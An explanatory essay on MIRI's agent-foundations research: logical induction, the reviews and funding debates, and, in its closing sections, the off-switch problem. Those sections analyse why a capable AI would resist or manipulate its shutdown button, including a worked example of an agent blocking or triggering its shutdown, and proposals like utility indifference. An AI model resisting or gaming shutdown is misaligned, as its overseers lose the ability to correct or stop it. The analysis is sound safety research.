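Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. On speed, he replied that existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable". This is a fair reply to someone who expected a practical algorithm, but it doesn't help the user who has to stop early. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had a similar worry about safety, because an inductively coherent system could be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. The adviser preferred work like the recent repair of Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error that tends to overestimate how good its situation is.

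### Learning when the answers come late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) uses statistics instead of logic. Its predictor learns from the results of small computations and has to predict the results of larger ones. Feedback takes longer to arrive for larger computations, with no limit on the delay. For example, if the predictor has to estimate for each n the probability that the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, it should settle on about 10% for the digits it can't yet compute. The paper mostly studies random outcomes instead of computations, because they provide a clear standard for the right probability.

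The predictor can consult a list of forecasters and has to learn which to trust. The usual method is to add up each forecaster's past errors, but this can fail when delays are long. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks for one prediction before showing the result. They then toss a second coin and ask for ten predictions of that one toss, then a third and ask for a hundred, and so on. A cautious forecaster always gives heads the correct 50% chance, while a gambler always gives it 100%. With squared errors, the cautious forecaster loses 0.25 on every prediction, and the gambler loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails.

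Suppose the first three coins land tails. After 111 predictions, the gambler has lost 111 points and the cautious forecaster 27.75. If the fourth coin lands heads, the cautious forecaster loses another 250 points over its thousand predictions and the gambler loses none. The gambler is now ahead, having lost 111 points to the forecaster's 277.75, because of a single lucky toss. A second gambler who always says tails will take the lead after a later coin lands tails, so the ranking never settles.

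Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions they made after learning the result of the last prediction compared. In the coin game this leaves one prediction per coin, so a gambler's lucky guess can no longer count as a thousand. The three researchers proved that if some forecaster on the list gives the best possible probabilities for part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions for that part get closer and closer to that forecaster's. This could take an extremely long time. They gave bounds on the time, but wrote that calling these bounds "weak" was an understatement.

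### Two reviewers and a gap in a proof

Both outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* were unimpressed, but they disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert, such as a postdoc or junior professor, would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write up a correct argument. The second estimate for the derivation alone is at least seven times the first, even though it is for a more experienced person.

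The reviewer who gave the shorter estimate seems to have based it partly on a misreading. They took the main result to be that the algorithm finishes in finite time, but the main theorem is about where its predictions converge. Soares still called the review quite good, agreed with nearly all of it and said the algorithm was easy to come up with.

The reviewers also disagreed about novelty. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other listed a body of work on delayed feedback and wrote that Garrabrant and his co-authors had misdescribed part of it, since a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári did not require bounded delays. The corrected version of *Asymptotic Convergence*, from September 2016, still says that the 2013 paper required them. A new researcher trying to learn from these reviews would have had trouble deciding whether to read more of the literature or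 look for a harder problem.

The reviewer who knew the literature also asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with a better record. Soares correctly answered that the coin game was designed to defeat this method. The other reviewer doubted the coin game, believing that the cautious forecaster does as well as anyone on average. That is true against any gambler chosen in advance. But if the gambler who did better is picked after a coin has been shown, the cautious forecaster is behind by at least 15% of the largest possible loss. The corrected paper defines regret by this comparison in hindsight, so its claim holds.

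The most serious criticism concerned Lemma 7, which the main theorem depended on. The lemma is roughly that the best possible forecaster can't have unlimited bad luck in its comparisons with the others. Let S_t be its bad luck after t comparisons. A standard kind of inequality bounds the chance that S_t reaches a fixed number M by e^(−bM), where b is a positive constant. The proof replaced M with a quantity that depended on the number of comparisons so far. But that number is random, because it depends on the outcomes, and the inequality doesn't allow a random M. The reviewer showed why with an extreme case in which M is S_t itself. S_t is then certain to reach M, but the bound can be below 1.

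The reviewer suggested proving the inequality separately for each fixed count t = 0, 1, 2, … and then adding up the chances. If the threshold is Λ + ct, where c is another positive constant, the chances add up to e^(−bΛ) / (1 − e^(−bc)). A large enough Λ makes this sum as small as one likes.

Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". He reported that Jessica Taylor's clarifications had dealt with two of the reviewer's other questions, about what information certain quantities depended on and whether they formed a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on its present one). He did not mention the random count. In the corrected paper, where the lemma is Lemma 1, Garrabrant and colleagues still write the inequality with the random count, but they then sum the bound over every possible value of the count. This is essentially the reviewer's remedy, so the gap was a fault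 in the write-up and doesn't invalidate the lemma.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought nobody should judge such work by its difficulty. In an email that Soares reprinted, he wrote that a hard-looking solution showed MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. He expected the ideas that would eventually go into a safe AI to take up three paragraphs and seem obvious to reviewers. This is a good reason not to dismiss EvOp for being easy. But many obvious ideas are useless, and Yudkowsky's view gives an outsider no way to tell them from the useful ones.

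### Why MIRI valued the two papers together

Before Open Philanthropy's reviews came out, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) called the papers perhaps its most significant results of the past year. The papers divided logical uncertainty into two problems that MIRI could now solve separately but not yet together. An inductively coherent program respects logical relations, but it may never settle on 10% as the probability that a digit of pi has a particular value. EvOp can settle on 10%, but it may give a claim and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1.

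Soares found it interesting that the simple brute-force way of getting each ability seemed incompatible with the other. He had made forecasts for the separate papers, and had also given a 70% chance that Paul Christiano would see the two together as legitimate progress.

At least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers also noticed this. The adviser was not excited by *Inductive Coherence*, but thought MIRI's trouble in reconciling it with another notion of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting, and could imagine that trouble leading to something useful. The two papers did more than restate a known confusion, because together they gave MIRI a definite next problem and made it fairly clear what a solution would have to do.

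### How logical induction works

MIRI announced a solution on 12 September 2016, less than five months after the first two papers. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a computable but inefficient algorithm, found by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, that gives high probabilities to provable statements well before anyone proves them. It also assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities.

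The algorithm works like a betting market. Every day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. A "deductive process", which one can think of as a community of mathematicians, keeps publishing proofs. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

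Judging whether a trader is making money requires valuing shares in statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant and his co-authors consider every way of labelling the statements true or false that fits the proofs published so far and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

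Suppose the market prices "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7" at $0.30 and its negation at $0.60. A trader can buy one share of each for $0.90. Exactly one will pay $1, so the trader is certain to gain $0.10 even before either claim is proved. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this every day without risk. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way forever, so its prices for a claim and its negation must approach a sum of $1.

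The market learns statistical patterns through a different kind of trade. Suppose about a tenth of the digits of pi in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are 7, but the market keeps pricing the claim that each one is 7 at $0.30. A trader who sells a share gains $0.30 if the digit isn't 7 and loses $0.70 if it is. The trader starts with $1, risks a tenth of its money each time, and waits for a proof of one digit before betting on the next. Its money is multiplied by 0.9 when the digit is 7 and by about 1.043 when it isn't. After 100 claims, ten of them true, it has 0.9^10 × 1.043^90, or about $15, and it could never have lost more than its original $1.

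The market has to lower its price to stop such traders. The price must approach $0.10 for digits too distant to compute, unless some efficient trader can predict them better than that. The trader who waits for each proof takes the same precaution as EvOp, which waits for one result before counting the next prediction.

To set its prices, the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose and combines all their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. For a single statement, such a price always exists. If the combined order is to buy even at $1, then $1 works, because a share never pays more than that. Similarly, $0 works if the order is to sell even at $0, because a share never pays less than nothing. Otherwise, the combined order is zero at some price in between, because traders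 have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Proving that such prices exist for many statements at once requires a fixed-point theorem.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same authors, lists twelve properties that researchers might want in a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a program can compute the inductor's probabilities, and efficient traders can't exploit it. The other ten follow from these two. This result met several, but not all, of the objections to the earlier papers.

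| Objection to the earlier papers | Does logical induction meet it? |
|---|---|
| It isn't clear why these properties are the right ones (*Inductive Coherence*) | Largely, since one criterion implies many of them |
| There are no natural examples (*Inductive Coherence*) | Yes, it can give 10% to a distant digit of pi |
| One forecaster must already be the best possible (*Asymptotic Convergence*) | Yes, it doesn't need an ideal trader |
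| The algorithm is far too slow (both) | No |
| The guarantees apply only in the long run (both) | No |

### The grant of 2017

The 2017 grant of $3.75 million came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous grant. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. But the main new evidence was the enthusiastic review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally.

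MIRI's supporters could reasonably see this as a vindication of its research taste. In April 2016 MIRI had said which two papers mattered and what work remained, and by September it had finished that work. Soares's comments to the reviewers are weaker evidence of foresight, because logical induction was already on the list of results for review when he made his forecasts, so he knew what the two papers had led to.

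MIRI had shown that it could recognise which unimpressive ideas would lead to a good theorem. But the advisers had mainly doubted that such theorems would make AI safer, and Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, their opinions still left it sceptical.

A critic could say that Open Philanthropy let one opinion outweigh those of the twelve people who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. The funder wrote that it had previously found nobody with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research, but it didn't say how many such people it had asked. That number affects how much the enthusiastic review should count. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 40% chance of loving a valuable result and a 10% chance of loving one that isn't valuable. If the funder asks one researcher, an enthusiastic review is four times as likely when the result is valuable. If it asks five, the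 chance that at least one of them loves the result is 92% when it's valuable and 41% when it isn't, which is only a little over twice as likely.

Still, the new review didn't invalidate the old ones, which were mostly about other work. In 2016 only Christiano and Daniel Dewey had assessed logical induction for the funder. Open Philanthropy concluded only that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value had become much more robust, not that MIRI's research was probably valuable. One well-qualified reviewer's enthusiasm is reasonable evidence for that claim. The review made it more credible that MIRI could do good mathematics, but it was much weaker evidence that AI developers needed the result.

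Garrabrant was also lucky that MIRI was already paying him, so he could keep working whatever outsiders thought of the first two papers. An independent newcomer with the same reviews might well have failed to get funding for the third.

### Uses and criticisms since 2016

Theorists took up the result quickly. By October 2016, two academic blogs, Shtetl-Optimized and the n-Category Café, had discussed it, and several follow-up posts had appeared on MIRI's research forum (MIRI, 2016). One post showed that the set of logical inductors isn't convex, so averaging the prices of two logical inductors doesn't always produce another. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer later developed a related theory of decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent keeps testing efficient strategies that are supposed to yield high rewards and follows those that do.

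*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. It explains why the market can't simply pay out when someone finds a proof. Such a market would only estimate whether a statement is provable, and some statements are neither provable nor refutable. Valuing shares under every consistent labelling gives these statements probabilities too, and ensures that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1.

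The practical objections still hold. Nobody can run the algorithm on problems of a useful size, and it doesn't indicate when its probabilities become trustworthy. Soares had hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help people design and understand AI systems, much as ordinary probability theory does. Ten years later, a few theorists use logical induction this way, but it isn't a standard tool for AI developers. Deep learning has produced systems that are good at mathematics without using logical induction. This supports the advisers' doubts about relevance, though it doesn't show that developers can safely do without a principled account of how those systems reason.

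### What machine-checked proof can settle

Checking a proof like that of Lemma 7 now takes much less work. Theorem provers, the kind of software that Fallenstein and Kumar used, accept a proof only if every step follows. Experts used to spend a long time translating written proofs into the formal language these programs use, but AI can now do much of this. The proof of Lemma 7 uses a random quantity where the inequality requires a fixed one, and a theorem prover would reject that step. A junior researcher can therefore reasonably hope to find a gap like this before a reviewer does.

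This would have changed little about the 2016 reviews. The outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* already accepted its mathematics, and a perfect proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* would still have assumed that one of the forecasters was the best possible. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to decide whether those definitions describe good reasoning and whether AI developers need a theory of it.

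Newcomers may even become harder to judge as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Reviewers in 2016 could treat the time a derivation would take as a rough sign of ability, although their estimates for the same paper ranged from days to weeks. When AI can do much of the proving, a difficult proof is weaker evidence of the submitter's ability, and reviewers have to give more weight to the choice of problem and definitions.

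## The dispute over whether the problems were worth solving

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of highly reliable agent design. A year earlier, the funder's reviewers had mostly considered how good MIRI's results were. Dewey asked whether completing MIRI's theory of reasoning and decision-making would help anyone build safe AI. His answer depended very little on the quality of any particular theorem, so a junior contributor could do little to change it by proving a better one.

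### The argument for the research

In more than 100 hours of drafting and talking with MIRI, Dewey and his colleagues had not managed to write down a detailed argument that captured MIRI's views well or persuaded him. He fell back on a simpler one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
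2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, they need to understand deeply what they are doing, and the description is the place to start.

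The research is supposed to protect against problems that nobody has thought of, and this rationale does not link any research topic to a particular failure. Dewey compared the research to the basic science of Faraday, Einstein and Turing.

He agreed that existing formal theories of reasoning were unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI said, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

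Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary, but he changed the third premise. He thought that some early design mistakes that look small would make a system extremely hard to align later. His example was the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, a choice that still causes security holes. Soares didn't think an advanced AI needed flawless code. He expected that a serious flaw would usually stop the system from working, or misalign it so obviously that its developers would notice. He worried that they might not work out how to fix the misalignment in time. Showing that most small mistakes are harmless would refute Dewey's version of the premise but not Soares's.

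Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems. He expected a better understanding of, say, counterfactual reasoning to help with many known failures at once, including deception and unstable goals. Dewey had still not stated the argument quite as Soares, MIRI's director, would have.

Other supporters of the research gave different arguments for it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four, which partly conflict. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety, however it compares with other work. A stronger one is that nobody can hope to align advanced AI while still confused about what an agent is, even if resolving the confusion never leads to an exact theory. The third and fourth require an exact theory. The third requires one good enough for someone to build at least one safe system from scratch,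 and the fourth requires one that people can use to predict roughly how any AI system will act, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for a theory of every system, although some critics, apparently including Dewey, seemed to think MIRI wanted one. A theorem could help someone design one safe system without helping anyone predict how other systems will act, so a judge had to know which argument the work was meant to support.

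### Dewey's objections and credences

Dewey thought early advanced AI systems probably wouldn't be understandable in MIRI's terms. He knew of no one who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The obvious candidates were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones, and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses this method to choose its actions. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making. He also suspected that any practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He put the chance that the research would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%.

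He was also concerned that few AI researchers supported the work. Given both concerns, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time advanced AI became possible. He assumed in this estimate that people did relatively little other alignment research.

But Dewey was about 75% confident that other ongoing research looked more promising. He was thinking mainly of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. He argued that a system that learned human preferences imperfectly could still be safe, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to see that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Such a system would ask when it was unsure, and the answers would correct its remaining errors. Dewey admitted that his arguments were loose.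 Once he counted other research, his credence in MIRI's research fell to about 10%, and he based his funding advice on that figure.

The drop from 20% to 10% means that Dewey expected other research to make MIRI's research unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. His 10% is higher than the 5% he would have got by multiplying 20% by the remaining 25%. This makes sense, because one approach can be more promising than another without making the other useless.

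A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is a good reason to fund some research, and Dewey said he was excited to support at least some of it. He also thought it would be wrong to put the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%. He wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out if he had underrated it, especially since few other funders would support it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

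### The missing advocates and MIRI's decision theory

Dewey expected good basic science to win over a reasonable number of outside researchers, even if they found its style strange. He relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who understood why alignment mattered. He knew them well enough to be fairly sure that their opinions were about the research itself.

He considered whether AI researchers were ignoring the work on agent design because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar way, but those handicaps couldn't fully explain the lack of interest. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed despite the same handicaps. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, and his students were publishing on how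 to specify values and make systems tolerate errors in them.

Dewey then raised a counterexample himself. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, but far fewer professional philosophers supported it than he would have expected for such good work.

The theory deals with cases like Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the player to take it alone. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both boxes, and people who follow it nearly always leave with just $1,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, recommends taking only the closed box. But if a gene causes both a disease and a liking for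 some harmless habit, it wrongly recommends giving up the habit, which does nothing to prevent the disease. MIRI wanted one simple rule that did well in both kinds of case. Soares reported that MIRI had found one by adding non-causal links to diagrams of cause and effect, such as the link between a decision and an accurate prediction of it.

Dewey's high opinion of this work came mostly from talking to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. He also knew of no good objections. He therefore kept his opinion and attributed other philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He accepted that the same could be true of AI researchers, but he knew of no similar group that had studied MIRI's other work closely and been impressed by it.

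This position is consistent, but it makes the field's overall silence weak evidence and leaves the judgement almost entirely to a few careful readers. Dewey's numbers fit this reading. If the drop from 25% to 20% reflects the missing advocates, their absence lowered his odds only from 1:3 to 1:4. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy found a careful and enthusiastic reader for logical induction. By Dewey's standard, this should have raised his estimate, though one enthusiast doesn't cancel out several doubtful advisers. Philosophers can also recognise good philosophy without knowing whether AI developers will need it, so the counterexample mostly concerns the quality of the work, while Dewey mainly doubted its usefulness.

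Dewey counted the lack of support against the research again when he considered how many new people it would bring into AI safety. Each use is reasonable, but together they can keep a topic unpopular, because a funder gives it less money and fewer people then learn enough to appreciate it. A later critic complained that Dewey had deferred to the taste of people who didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. This criticism is fair about AI researchers in general, but not about the advisers, whose opinions Dewey weighted most.

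### Soares on pulling loose threads

In his 2016 comments, Soares explained how MIRI found its problems. Its researchers imagined trying to design an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they couldn't overcome even in principle. He compared this to tugging on a loose thread to see where it leads, an approach he thought was common in science and had produced many breakthroughs.

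Soares gave the example of a function *f* that takes an AI system's next action and returns a number for how good the world will be if the system takes it. The system has to find an action that makes *f* large, but it can't compute *f* in full, which makes this a problem of logical uncertainty. Its designers also have to choose the right *f*, which requires a decision theory that covers the actions the system won't in fact take. It worried him that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle.

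A researcher always has to choose among many unresolved questions. Soares had admitted that this choice rested on mathematical intuitions that were hard to convey, but he hoped people would find it easier to judge those intuitions objectively over time, as MIRI built a track record of solving its problems or failing to.

Logical induction is evidence in MIRI's favour. But Dewey doubted that AI developers would ever use such results, and MIRI could have solved every problem on its list without showing that developers would use the solutions.

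### MIRI's changes of direction

In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research, which Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update* as building software to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. Soares wrote that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this work either, so judging it relied on the same taste. MIRI kept the technical details private. Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

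Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares had expected a track record to settle the argument, but he didn't know whether they had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. These explanations have very different implications for MIRI's research taste, and outsiders couldn't investigate them because they hadn't seen the work.

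MIRI did not conclude that its critics had been right. It said it was giving up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time available, and it remained pessimistic about most other proposals for alignment. It also continued its agent foundations research. Its favourite public results of 2020 were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one describes the situation, and infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version of Kosoy's work on approximate computation, a draft of which had divided the 2016 reviewers. Publication is decent evidence that the mathematics was sound, but it does not address Dewey's doubt.

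MIRI made a larger change in 2024, when public communication and policy became its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It hoped for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. At the end of June, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left to work independently (MIRI, 2024). Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team, and more than a month later he had no job or funding.

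MIRI had mainly lost confidence that anyone would solve the problems soon enough, not necessarily that they were worth solving. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring research it still thought somebody needed to do, since the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time.

So far, Dewey has been right about applicability, since developers have built today's most capable AI systems without MIRI's theories. People still disagree about whether building them this way is safe enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, but it also warns that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Dewey's comparison also left out a possible downside of working close to machine learning. According to *What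 just happened?*, "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading companies advance AI's capabilities. MIRI's kind of research might carry the same risk, and Rice and Manheim say this is partly why Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory, stopped working on it.

Agent foundations now survives as a small field of scattered researchers who don't all agree on what it can achieve. One early contributor, whose work was the basis for MIRI's results on programs that cooperate, said in 2026 that he saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now under development. He called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

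### The 2025 exchange about experiments

Other researchers still expect the work to make AI safer. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and that he struggles to think of how experiments would be relevant. He argued that powerful agents don't exist yet, that creating one for an experiment would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He also thinks he lacks understanding rather than data, because what people already know about agents contains the answers, much as axioms already determine whether a conjecture is true. He takes as his example the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without running experiments.

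In a reply longer than the essay, an anonymous commenter who didn't work on AI safety argued that for every mathematical model that captures something complicated in the real world, vastly more look similar but don't. Without experiments, a theorist can prove theorem after theorem about a model and never find out that it doesn't fit. People are misled about this because they hear only about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful. The commenter added that agents can already be studied, in the form of human beings and AI models that anyone can test cheaply. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which may be just as messy.

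Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that came from thought and mathematics, including Einstein's thought experiments and information theory, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that scientists kept those ideas because they later checked them against observations, and that experiments are meant to weed out bad ideas. This seems right, but it is an argument for testing a theory at some point, not necessarily at the start.

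Altair said much the same. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. When someone compared the field to string theory, he replied that he wanted testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That goal fits poorly with his reason for not experimenting on existing models. If the finished theory will apply to those models, experiments on them can already help him rule out bad assumptions.

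Altair's example of Turing also has a weakness, because Turing was working on a problem that mathematicians already wanted solved. Altair thought Turing had wanted to help people build better computers, but two readers doubted this, and one pointed out that the 1936 paper addressed David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given mathematical statement is provable. Mathematicians could therefore see what Turing had achieved before anyone built a computer. Altair has no agreed problem like Hilbert's, so his readers have to wait for an application or trust his taste.

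Much of the disagreement is about whether agency is like computation, which turned out to have a simple and general theory, or like an ecosystem, which scientists have to observe and simulate because a few principles don't determine enough of what happens. Nobody in the discussion could show which it was. Richard Ngo, whom the critic had quoted as a sceptic about elegant theories of intelligence, said he had changed his mind dramatically and now largely believed in them.

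### What this meant for newcomers

Suppose a student solves one of MIRI's open problems. One judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the problem matters, and another agrees with Dewey and says 10%. If each values the solution in proportion, it is worth 0.80 to the first judge and 0.10 to the second. The first judge would value work half as good at 0.40, which is still four times the second judge's value for the full solution, so the student would gain more by finding a sympathetic judge than by improving the mathematics.

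Newcomers also learned very little from rejection. A student can fix a wrong proof, but if the judge doesn't think the problem is worth solving, the student has to change the judge's view of how people will build advanced AI. Soares had failed to do that in many hours of conversation. Newcomers could reasonably work on whatever their most likely employer believed in, but they then depended on the employer not changing its mind. After MIRI changed direction in 2020, some of the staff who had worked on its 2017 project left. MIRI had kept that work private, so they probably had little of it to show the next person who judged them.

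Dewey had described a kind of result that might impress both sides. He said that attempts to apply an axiomatic theory to real AI systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his credence. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who took part in the 2025 discussion, had tried something like this. He predicted that language models, even without extra training, would be reasonably good at the prediction task for which Solomonoff induction is the ideal, and they apparently were. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and the result didn't fix a problem in any AI system. But the prediction could have failed, and a sceptic could check it without sharing Wyeth's intuitions.

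## The off-switch problem and what counted as progress

Dewey and MIRI could not settle whether agent foundations would help anyone build safe AI. An easier question is whether researchers who accept a problem are making progress on it. The off-switch problem is a good example, because people have worked on it since 2010 and made several proposals precise enough for others to prove wrong.

The off-switch problem is how to design a capable AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to resist, even without a survival instinct, because it expects to achieve less of the goal once it is off. If its programmers add code that shuts it down, and it can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to delete the shutdown code.

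### Yudkowsky's stages of progress

In the 2016 email that Soares reprinted, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the off-switch problem to explain what progress looks like. At first, people only joke that they want AI systems to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous. Next, they realise that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to its switch. Then somebody solves this for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Much later, somebody finds a version that works with the machine learning methods in use by then.

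Yudkowsky thought a lot of the benefit came from getting more people past the joke. A student who knows that one simple proposal fails won't build a dangerous system without first looking for a repair. This benefit doesn't depend on difficult mathematics, and he expected even the final solution to look obvious afterwards. He compared the solution to causal models, which rest on a simple idea even though the computer scientist Judea Pearl proved many complicated things about them.

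On this view, a proposal can fail completely and still count as progress. Yudkowsky's example was one by Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

### Armstrong's compensation term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign that it was turning against people. A very intelligent system could take control of the explosives or of the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

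Designers can't easily set the value of destruction by hand. They would need to know how much the system values turning against them, and if they knew that, they could remove the temptation directly. Armstrong proposed using the system's own utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. For an off button, his method works like this:

1. Let u be the value that the agent originally gives to an outcome.
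2. Given everything that has happened so far, let N be the average value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the average value it expects if somebody does.
3. Leave u unchanged for outcomes in which nobody presses the button. For the others, replace it with v = u − P + N.

The compensation is N − P, so v averages P + (N − P) = N across the outcomes in which somebody presses the button. This is also what the agent expects if nobody presses it.

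Suppose an agent runs a factory. It expects a value of 100 if it keeps running and 10 if it shuts down, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. It can spend 5 units of the factory's output on blocking the button or on tricking someone into pressing it. Neither plan is certain to work.

| Action | Chance of a press | Value without compensation | Value with compensation |
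|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20% | 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 82 | 100 |
| Spend 5 on blocking it | 1% | 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 10 = 94.15 | 95 |
| Spend 5 on causing a press | 99% | 0.01 × 95 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.85 | 95 |

Without compensation, the agent blocks the button. If its designers raised the value of shutdown to 200 to prevent this, the agent would do better by causing a press, with an expected value of 0.01 × 95 + 0.99 × 200 = 198.95, compared with 120 for leaving the button alone. With compensation, it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button, so it would lose 5 units by interfering.

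Armstrong also considered changing the agent's beliefs so that it would think the explosion impossible. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, his forum post on the idea, he warned that a superintelligent system might work out why people had done this and change its beliefs back. It seemed evident to him that a system with the compensation term would normally keep the term if it rewrote itself, but he warned that this was "not automatically true".

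### Why the agent lets the button break

In October 2014 MIRI announced a paper that showed how serious this gap was. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Armstrong was one of the co-authors, so he helped publish the case against a version of his own idea. The paper has five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

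1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent this.
3. It doesn't try to cause it.
4. It builds new agents and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and his co-authors used one utility function for normal operation and another for shutting down safely, and joined them with a compensation term like Armstrong's. They proved that the agent would shut down when told to and would have no incentive to change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed. But they also proved that it would have no incentive to keep its shutdown behaviour.

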